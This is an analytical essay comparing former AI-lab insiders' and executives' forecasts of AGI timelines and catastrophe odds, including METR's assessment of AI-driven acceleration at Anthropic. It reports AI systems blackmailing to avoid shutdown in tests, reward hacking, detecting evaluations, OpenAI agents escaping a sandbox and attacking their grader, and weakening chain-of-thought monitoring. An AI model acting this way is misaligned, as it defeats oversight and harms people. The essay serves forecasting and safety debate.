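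At Google DeepMind, the two most prominent forecasters differ by a year or two, probably because they define AGI differently. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029, according to an October 2026 report in The Free Press Journal. He requires AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Shane Legg, another co-founder, uses the term "minimal AGI" for a system that can do the cognitive things people typically can. On 25 November 2026, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional figure of 65%, according to Digg. His forecast has changed less than almost anyone else's in the field, as he has given roughly even odds of AGI by 2028 for more than a decade.

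### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion was 2028, and the other authors' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Scott Alexander suggested on Astral Codex Ten that readers treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with about a one-in-five chance of events moving that quickly.

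Even the claim that 2027 was the most likely year needs qualifying. In the later comment thread *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one of the team recalls that most of their modes (most likely years) were around 2027 or 2028. Another commenter points out that if a writer repeatedly picks the most likely next event, the story will tend to end too early. Suppose a story has four steps, each with an average wait of six months and the same chance of happening each day until it does. The most likely wait for each step is zero, so a story built from the most likely waits takes no time, but the most likely total for the four steps is 18 months.

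The team's dates then moved later. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an *Automated Coder* was late 2029. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It should arrive before an AI that can take over research as a whole, so the delay since April was longer than the difference between the dates suggests.

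In April 2026 the median moved earlier, to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) relied mainly on METR's *time horizon*, which measures AI by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks it can do. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also reduced the length of the tasks that an Automated Coder would need to complete with 80% success, from three years of a person's work to one. This second change removes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months each, it alone brings the date forward by about six months. He made it because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which is a reasonable but rather subjective basis.

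By August the team preferred another method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) assume that the speedup minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI was making coding twice as fast, that the speedup minus one was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. The speedup minus one therefore had to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

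The date depends heavily on the starting value, which nobody knows well. A METR study had found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the true speedup were already 10, the same formula would put the date about five months away.

After weighing all their methods, the three authors gave these dates for an Automated Coder in August, assuming that companies went as fast as they could:

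| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo, the only one of the three known to have worked at a leading lab, gives the earliest median and is by far the most confident. One person is too few to generalize from, but his column is probably a better guide to former insiders' views than the team's average, which is later.

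The team also checked the scenario against events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, the events it sets in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They raised the figure to about 75% in July, and the August update put it at 70% to 90%. That range put events roughly two to five months behind the scenario sixteen months after its publication.

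### METR's measurement

The team changed its forecast because of evidence from inside Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small group spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on models, computing and staffing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the group found most informative.

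METR's main published measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR rounds this to about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

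Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from that error.

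The change in pace is clear only when unreleased models are included, so outsiders had little chance of seeing it for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from one jump.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Its reasons for the 80% figure are redacted.

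### The November update

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded five days later and concluded that AI itself has sped up progress to about 1.7 times its old pace. Simple arithmetic gets close to this figure. A pace of 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would bring the pace to about 1.7.

They place this five months ahead of *AI 2027*, where AI gives progress the same boost in about April 2027. The size of the lead depends on how one converts the story's multipliers, which cover only algorithms, into a multiplier for overall AI progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in 2025 that algorithms account for half of progress. On that assumption, the story's multiplier of 1.5 in 2026 makes overall progress 1.25 times as fast, and its multiplier of 3 in January 2027 makes overall progress twice as fast. With this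 cruder conversion, the story's overall multiplier passes 1.7 around the end of 2026, which reduces reality's lead from five months to about two.

The comparison concerns how much AI is speeding up research, not how capable it has become. The team could therefore find reality behind the story in August and ahead of it in November without contradicting itself, though the new measurement clearly surprised them. In August, even under Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4%.

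The team now expects a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, with individual medians ranging from May to November. In August, Kokotajlo was the most bullish member and gave a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. Team members also give a 35% to 65% chance that *top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI), which matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

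They tried several methods, most of which extend a recent trend:

| What the method uses | Predicted date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra speedup that comes with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
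| Their earlier model, keeping only simulated futures with a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Several of these methods draw on the same year of data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The February 2027 result is also the least reliable. The authors get it by keeping only the small fraction of simulations that match METR's estimate, so it comes from the extreme tail of a model that had just failed a test. The predicted date is later if the simulations must also show a speedup of 1.2 in May. The authors discuss why the model was wrong but reach no firm conclusion.

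### How much faster must the researchers be working?

A 1.7-fold or twofold acceleration implies a much bigger change in the work of individual researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, any speedup in overall progress has to come from algorithms. Suppose algorithms and compute each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, triple their old contribution. If algorithms had contributed twice as much as compute, their contribution would have to grow 2.5-fold. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

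Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of experiments doesn't change, then labour has to increase by the square of the desired speedup, so a two- to threefold speedup requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that labour would have to increase roughly tenfold. Anthropic's employees informally put the figure at about twelve.

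Other estimates are far lower. In July, METR's Kwa (2026) inferred that AI had at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, based on an eightfold rise in the amount of code the company was merging. Some of Kwa's METR colleagues thought this inference was wrong. Kwa's estimate covered only coding agents in the second quarter of 2026, so the estimates don't strictly conflict, but a rise from about twofold to tenfold within a few months would be extraordinary.

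### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings. Two weeks later, he argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people were inferring too much from them.

METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which is weak evidence about how soon an automated researcher would lead to AI that beats experts at everything. People with long timelines have usually doubted that second step because they think AI will need data from fields outside AI research, which may be slow to collect. Tadepalli finds this plausible but says he hasn't studied it enough to take a side. The objection is a good reason to doubt the 35% to 65% given for TED-AI, but it doesn't affect the date for SAR. Lifland and colleagues don't treat the step as automatic either. Some of them think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 but give TED-AI less than an even chance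 by the end of that year.

Tadepalli's objection about computing power does apply to SAR. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but not the compute that researchers use for experiments. He expects that Anthropic gave its researchers more experiments to run as they became more productive, because a company has good reason to do so. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, doubling experimental compute speeds up software progress by a factor of 2^0.45, an increase of about 37%, and overall progress by 24%.

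In a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) attributed less than half of the acceleration to AI. On METR's benchmark figure, this would reduce the speedup due to AI from about 1.7 to less than 1.45.

One could reply that AI still caused the increase if Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive. But the distinction matters for a forecast because software can improve at very little cost, while each doubling of experimental compute needs twice as many chips.

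In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) answers the objection only in part. He argues that anyone who accepts that progress is faster, but doubts that AI's labour is responsible, should conclude that each unit of research effort produces more progress than they had thought, which would also strengthen the feedback loop. This conclusion doesn't follow if the extra effort came from extra experiments, as Tadepalli believes. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than he did before, but still considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

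Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made researchers seven times faster, though he had earlier shown that a speedup of that size would be enough to explain most of the acceleration. Under Greenblatt's formula, seven times the labour is worth about 11 times the experimental compute, so Anthropic should be willing to lose up to 91% of that compute to keep its AI models. Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its own researchers how much they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its people. By the same formula, giving up 30% of compute corresponds to a speedup of only about 1.3 times.

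That comparison is less damaging than it seems, because GPT-5.2 was already a capable coding model and the researchers were valuing the improvement over it, not the benefit of having AI at all. They also don't work for Anthropic. The true figure for Anthropic could be well above 1.3 and still well below seven, which would make METR's 80% too high.

Finally, Tadepalli points to Google DeepMind, which caught up with the other two leading companies in late 2026 even though its research seemed less automated than Anthropic's. This is evidence that a company can catch up by means other than automating research. It is weaker evidence about how much AI is helping Anthropic, because DeepMind could have closed the gap with more chips or better management.

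Together, the objections make the high end of the TED-AI range hard to defend but leave SAR in 2027 a serious possibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts its probability somewhat below 50%. He had already expected much of what METR found, because the companies had been saying for months that their research was accelerating. On this question, executives with access to the internal data were closer to METR's result than the former insiders' model was.

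### Former insiders with later dates

Karpathy co-founded OpenAI and left for the second time in 2024. In October 2025 he told Patel that AGI was still about a decade away. He thought AI agents lacked several abilities an employee needs, such as continuing to learn on the job. A month later Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, told Patel that an AI that can learn as well as a person and then become superhuman was 5 to 20 years away. He thought current models generalise much worse than people do. Sutskever was by then running a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, so he is another person who fits both groups.

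Both men spoke before the advances of 2026, so their forecasts may not match what they would have said a year later. Still, they show that leaving OpenAI does not by itself lead someone to forecast an early date. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, gave a far earlier one. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

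### The dates side by side

| Speaker | Date of statement | Milestone | Year | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Former insiders and their teams** | | | | |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | AI that can do an AI researcher's job | 2027 | Plausible date from trends |
| Kokotajlo | April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2027; 2028 | Mode; median |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | About 2035 | Rough estimate |
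| Sutskever | November 2025 | AI that learns like a person, then surpasses people | 2030 to 2045 | Range |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | Median |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | SAR | May to November 2027 | Authors' medians |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI | Before 2028 | 35% to 65% chance |
| **Serving executives and their companies** | | | | |
| Altman | September 2024 | Superintelligence | About 2030 to 2032 | Possible date |
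| Amodei | October 2024 | Powerful AI | 2026 | As early as |
| Altman | January 2025 | AGI | By January 2029 | Probable |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Expected date |
| Amodei | February 2026 | Country of geniuses | Early 2027 to early 2029 | About 50% chance |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Goal |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Expected range |
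| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 | 65% chance |

On the fairest comparison for spring 2025, Anthropic's expected date was about a year earlier than Kokotajlo's median. By late 2026 the order had reversed. The AI Futures Project's medians for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) were four to ten months earlier than OpenAI's goal for an automated researcher, and OpenAI could meet that goal with a system well short of SAR. Legg's 65% probability of minimal AGI is at the top of the project's range for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), but minimal AGI is a far easier milestone, so the project probably expected powerful AI sooner than Legg did.

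Both groups' forecasts are far from outside opinion. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the results, published as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) said 2047, both assuming that it happens this century.

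The milestone explains some of the difference, because "every occupation" allows no exceptions. But the panel asked only for 90th-percentile performance, while TED-AI has to match the best experts, so the definitions are unlikely to explain a twenty-year gap. The panel also answered before METR's assessment came out, and some members may have changed their forecasts since. Even if the panel's forecast moved ten years earlier, it would still be much further from Kokotajlo's and Amodei's forecasts than those two have ever been from each other.

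## How much weight does each group give to disaster?

Kokotajlo and Amodei have never been more than a few years apart on when powerful AI will arrive, but they give very different odds that it will end in disaster. How much someone writes about risk is a poor guide to the odds they give. Amodei said in his most hopeful essay that most people underestimate how bad the risks could be. Altman called superhuman AI a threat to human existence in 2015, described its arrival as gentle in 2025, and by late 2026 had moved part of the way back toward his 2015 view.

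### How much of each text is about risk?

Amodei opens *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) by explaining why he usually writes about AI's dangers. He thinks market forces will deliver many of its benefits anyway, whereas people's choices can still change the risks a great deal, so attention to risks does more good. He also worries about sounding like a propagandist, dislikes hearing AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and thinks that talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes readers take the subject less seriously. He made an exception for this essay because he thought fear was not enough to motivate people and they also needed something to fight for.

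The argument about market forces applies to OpenAI as much as to Anthropic, but Altman made the opposite choice. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he gives a list of two items, which are solving alignment and spreading superintelligence widely. The alignment item is 71 words long, about 4% of the post, and more than half of it is his example of the social media feed. Elsewhere in the post, he notes that a small misalignment could do a lot of harm in a system with hundreds of millions of users. He doesn't mention weapons or the possibility that people could lose control of AI altogether.

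The table compares his post with Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* and an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*. The shares for Amodei's essay are rough estimates based on the length of the text between headings, excluding footnotes. The remainder is his introduction, his conclusion and a short section on indirect effects, which has no column. For the two shorter texts, the table gives counts of passages or sections.

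| Text | Loss of control | Misuse for destruction | Concentration of power | Job loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) | One list item and a sentence | Nothing | Part of one list item | A few sentences, mostly reassuring |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) | About a quarter | Just under a fifth | Just under a fifth | Just under a fifth, including concentration of wealth |
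| *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) | Four of six sections | Part of one section | One sentence | A clause |

A story like *AI 2027* can't be divided up this way, because one event may involve several risks at once. But both of its endings depend on whether people keep control of the AI, and even the better one leaves a small committee in charge of it. In the July 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo lists five problems with building superintelligence in rising order of concern, from mass job loss through world war to AIs that nobody can control.

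### Altman's two-step plan

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complains that Altman's first step amounts to "solve alignment" and his second to muddling through. Altman doesn't suggest how to solve alignment, or that it might be hard. His confidence that society will adapt also applies only to changes that people survive, since nobody could learn from a mistake that killed everyone.

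Mowshowitz also finds a conflict within Altman's plan. Altman wants AI to act on what people collectively want, but he also wants to give individual users a lot of freedom. When these aims are incompatible, somebody has to decide which takes priority, and Altman leaves that decision to a conversation he hopes the world will start soon.

Expecting a technical plan from a short post about the future would be unfair, and Mowshowitz accepts that these questions weren't the point of it. He also partly defends Altman's vagueness about policy. Naming a painful trade-off early invites attack before it is clear that the trade-off is necessary, and a much richer society could settle some of these matters later. That defence works for welfare policy but much less well for alignment, which Altman himself puts first.

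Lifland, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had a different objection, which was that the social media example makes the problem sound like a choice between people's short-term and long-term wishes. He was most worried that nobody would be able to align superintelligence with any goal at all. The example does seem to reflect Altman's concerns. In October 2025, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about it taking over on purpose.

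### The five risks in *The Adolescence of Technology*

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei imagines 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. They can act ten times as fast as anyone else. He then lists five things a national security adviser should worry about.

*Autonomy risks* come from the goals of the AIs themselves. Amodei thinks a "country" of AIs would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. His evidence that it might choose to comes largely from Anthropic's own tests. When researchers told Claude that they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch, and other companies' models often did the same. In another experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where it could. It cheated, then began to behave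 badly in other ways, as if it had decided that it was a bad person. Anthropic solved this by telling Claude to cheat because doing so would help the researchers understand their training tasks.

Tests before release may miss such problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified some of its safety evaluations as tests. Another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings so that it no longer treated its situation as a test.

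*Misuse for destruction* mostly means biological weapons. Killing on a huge scale takes both skill and the wish to do it, and few people have both, because those with the necessary training usually have careers and a lot to lose. An AI that could guide an unskilled person through the whole process would remove that protection. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. Amodei thinks the best objection is that most people who would want to do this may lack the patience for months of work, even with help. He considers that too weak a safeguard to rely on, since one patient attacker would be enough to cause a disaster.

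Amodei worries more about misuse for seizing power, probably a good deal more. Dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, whereas armed drones and automated surveillance would not. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among dangerous actors, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He admits that naming AI companies is awkward for him. Kokotajlo has a similar fear about the American government. He told Rodriguez that no president could use nuclear weapons to become dictator of the United States, but that superintelligence would be extremely effective in a domestic power struggle.

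*Economic disruption* covers Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. When machines took over farming, farm workers could move to factories. Amodei doubts that office workers will have a similar option, because AI will be good at the new jobs too. He also worries that ordinary people will lose political influence once the economy no longer needs their work. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP, and Elon Musk's, at roughly $700 billion, was already a larger share.

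Only about 3% of the essay covers *indirect effects*, such as unwise changes to human biology, religions invented by AI, and people who let an AI tell them what to do all day.

Kokotajlo would probably agree with most of this list, but he and Amodei disagree about autonomy risks. Amodei gives these the most space in his essay, but he treats them as one serious danger among several and thinks that better training, inspection of models' internal workings, disclosure and regulation can together deal with them.

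### The argument about "doomerism"

Amodei uses "doomerism" to mean the belief that disaster is inevitable and, more broadly, a quasi-religious way of talking about AI risk. He calls the belief false and self-fulfilling. He thinks some of the least sensible people discussing AI risk became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and provoked a backlash.

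In the argument Amodei rejects, developers train an AI on a great many tasks. More power helps with nearly all of them, so the AI learns to seek power in general, and eventually seeks it in the real world at people's expense. Amodei replies that this argument is vague and rests on hidden assumptions, and that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often neat theories about it turn out wrong. He says one of these assumptions is that an AI pursues a single narrow goal with perfect consistency, whereas real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and personalities from the text they learn from.

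He keeps a weaker version of the argument, in which training produces many kinds of strange behaviour. Some of it will be persistent and focused, and some of that will be destructive. A model might, for instance, imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or conclude from what it has read about ethics that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz calls Amodei's account of the pessimists a straw man. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, who says the number of goals an AI has makes no difference, because one that wants both paperclips and staples has as much use for power as one that wants only paperclips. Mowshowitz adds that an AI guided by virtues or rules would also find power useful, and that the messy psychology of current models will probably fade as they become more capable. He thinks "autonomy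 risks" is much too mild a name for an AI takeover.

Yudkowsky is right about the number of goals. But Amodei's stronger point is that an AI's character may shape how it pursues its goals, and the paperclip example doesn't refute that. Although power is useful, it doesn't quite follow that an AI would seize it. Many people would like a promotion but would never consider blackmail to get one. The main disagreement is over whether an AI much more capable than any person would keep a well-behaved character, and nobody had direct evidence about that in January 2026.

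Mowshowitz has a better case when he says Amodei ends his forecast too early. A country of geniuses would immediately start building something smarter, so a plan for living with the geniuses covers only a short period. *AI 2027* also treats them as a short stage, lasting about six months.

Kokotajlo, like most people who disagree with Amodei, doesn't think misalignment is inevitable. Amodei rejects inevitability too, but he also denies that misalignment is "even probable, from first principles", and Kokotajlo disagrees with him about that.

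### Stated probabilities

Kokotajlo's best-known figure is the 70% chance of AI going horribly wrong in the title of his interview on *The Diary of a CEO*, released on 13 July 2026. Ryuta Hamamoto of the company TIMEWELL points out on its blog that Kokotajlo meant a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control. Many people took the figure for the probability of human extinction.

Amodei estimates a 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which doesn't date the estimate. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Amodei's company, Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* adds that this was a personal estimate, and that Hubinger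 considers the risk from current models low but worries about superintelligence that emerges from recursive self-improvement.

| Speaker | Date | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, former insider | July 2026 | Very large catastrophe in which AIs take control | 70% |
| Kokotajlo | July 2026 | AIs turn on people, under current conditions | More likely than not |
| Kokotajlo | July 2026 | Total catastrophe, even with Plan A | About 15% |
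| Amodei, serving executive | Reported September 2026 | Catastrophic outcome | 10–25% |
| Hubinger, serving researcher | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | Over 10% |
| Musk, serving executive | Reported September 2026 | "Doom", not defined | About 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | Reported September 2026 | "Doom", not defined | 10–20% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | Reported September 2026 | "Doom", not defined | 99.99% |

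Altman is missing because neither his posts nor his remarks to Axios include a number. Hinton is also a former insider, having left Google in 2023, but his range falls within Amodei's, so Kokotajlo's 70% doesn't represent everyone who has left a lab.

The forecasts also cover different outcomes. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control. Amodei's "catastrophic outcome" could cover a terrorist attack with millions of deaths, which Kokotajlo's figure leaves out. If so, the two are further apart on AI takeover than their figures are. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is making a wild guess. The difference between 15% and 20% therefore means little, though the difference between 20% and 70% is large enough to matter.

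Kokotajlo's figures also depend heavily on what governments do. Plan A, the delay described in *AI 2040*, rests on a verified agreement between the United States and China. Its authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. If the total catastrophe in the 15% figure means roughly the same as the catastrophe in the 70% figure, then Kokotajlo's risk without the plan must be somewhere between 73% and 84%. (With a 20% chance of the plan, it is (0.70 − 0.20 × 0.15) ÷ 0.80, or about 84%.)

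Amodei therefore gives the world as it is roughly the same odds that Kokotajlo gives a world with a superpower agreement and a decade of delay. When Amodei said in January that "our odds are good", he did so on the condition that people act decisively and carefully. But the action he had in mind at that point was mostly chip export controls and transparency laws, which is far less than Plan A.

### What changed in 2026

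In January, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would do the same work nearly as fast, and that if democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He said much stronger action might become necessary, but only if there were better evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two things had convinced him in the few months before September. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. He feared that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

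The second was an incident OpenAI disclosed in July. *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped from a sealed environment during an internal cybersecurity test, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Amodei describes the agents as a swarm that behaved like a fanatically devoted collective. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. According to Axios, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response.

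Amodei thinks the damage was small because the agents weren't capable enough to do more. He worries that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), an equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible cost at hundreds of billions of dollars. He says similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so he doesn't blame this one on a single company's carelessness.

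This prediction assumes that capability rises while alignment stays the same. That may not hold, since Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents in the incident also kept to one of their limits by not trying to manipulate people. But they ignored other values that OpenAI had taught them in different settings, and a more capable agent could cause a disaster by ignoring just one important value.

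Pachocki's essay, published on 6 September, is the more technical of the two and in some ways the more worrying. He describes two main methods of training a model to behave well and finds a weakness in each. The first, rewarding good behaviour, works in most cases but can fail in situations unlike those in training. The second builds on the well-behaved patterns a model learns from its initial training text. Enough further training on very hard goals can weaken these patterns, until the model adjusts its good-sounding reasoning to fit whatever goal it is pursuing.

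Since neither method is reliable, OpenAI has to check the results, mainly by reading the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI rewards the model for its results and avoids judging the reasoning, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki says the company can rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do much more without writing their reasoning out. *AI 2027* centres on a similar problem, though its fictional company deliberately gives up readable reasoning for speed.

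Pachocki concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He sees one strong argument for continuing quickly, that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI, but he doesn't think this excuses recklessness. Yet he says OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier.

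Altman's public statements changed more slowly. On 25 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, he said on a podcast that the singularity would be "hugely positive". By September he was telling Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many ways and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* describes a post in which he and Pachocki backed away from fully autonomous AI research by 2028 and wrote about people and machines working together.

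For Altman this was partly a return to an older position, and *The Gentle Singularity* looks more like an exception than his usual view. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports that in 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

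Many of the executives' own staff were also alarmed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 people at the leading Western labs, including chief scientists and co-founders, asked the US government to support an international effort to make deliberate pacing possible. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear in private.

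If that is true, some of the change in 2026 was in what executives would say publicly, and their beliefs may have changed less. Coxon is one witness and doesn't name the executives. Hubinger confirmed part of the account, writing that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone. He added that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. His assessment is much closer to Kokotajlo's view than to the optimism of Amodei's January essay.

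### Is disaster the default?

By the autumn of 2026, Amodei and Kokotajlo agreed that safety work needed more time than the race allowed, but they disagreed about what would happen without it. Kokotajlo expects disaster unless governments step in. Amodei had rejected in January the claim that something will go wrong "by default". By autumn he wanted governments to help slow development, but he still presented AI as a technology that careful companies could build safely.

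They also disagree about how much time is enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He says researchers can now gain almost endless insight from current models.

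Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that solving alignment would probably take more than a year, and that a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans were working on it. He finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed. He thinks people probably could solve alignment if they carried out Plan A really well, but he doesn't expect them to, so he is pessimistic about the politics as well as the engineering.

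His main technical reason is that failures can stay hidden. A clever, misaligned AI might realise that it is misaligned and hide this until hiding it no longer matters, so studying its behaviour would teach researchers very little. Amodei accepts that this could happen, and says in his January essay that some flaws may only become evident when it is too late. He seems to expect researchers to find enough of the other flaws first. To do that, they need to see what a model is really doing, and Pachocki's account of OpenAI's monitoring is evidence that this was getting harder in 2026.

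## What does each group ask governments and companies to do?

By November 2026, Kokotajlo, Amodei and Altman all wanted limits on AI development, but they disagreed about what would make companies comply. Kokotajlo's team wanted a treaty that the United States and China could enforce against each other. Amodei wanted an American agency with the power to stop a training run. Altman wanted the leading companies to agree on limits, but his company's proposal didn't name anyone to enforce them.

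### A race, a treaty or a ban

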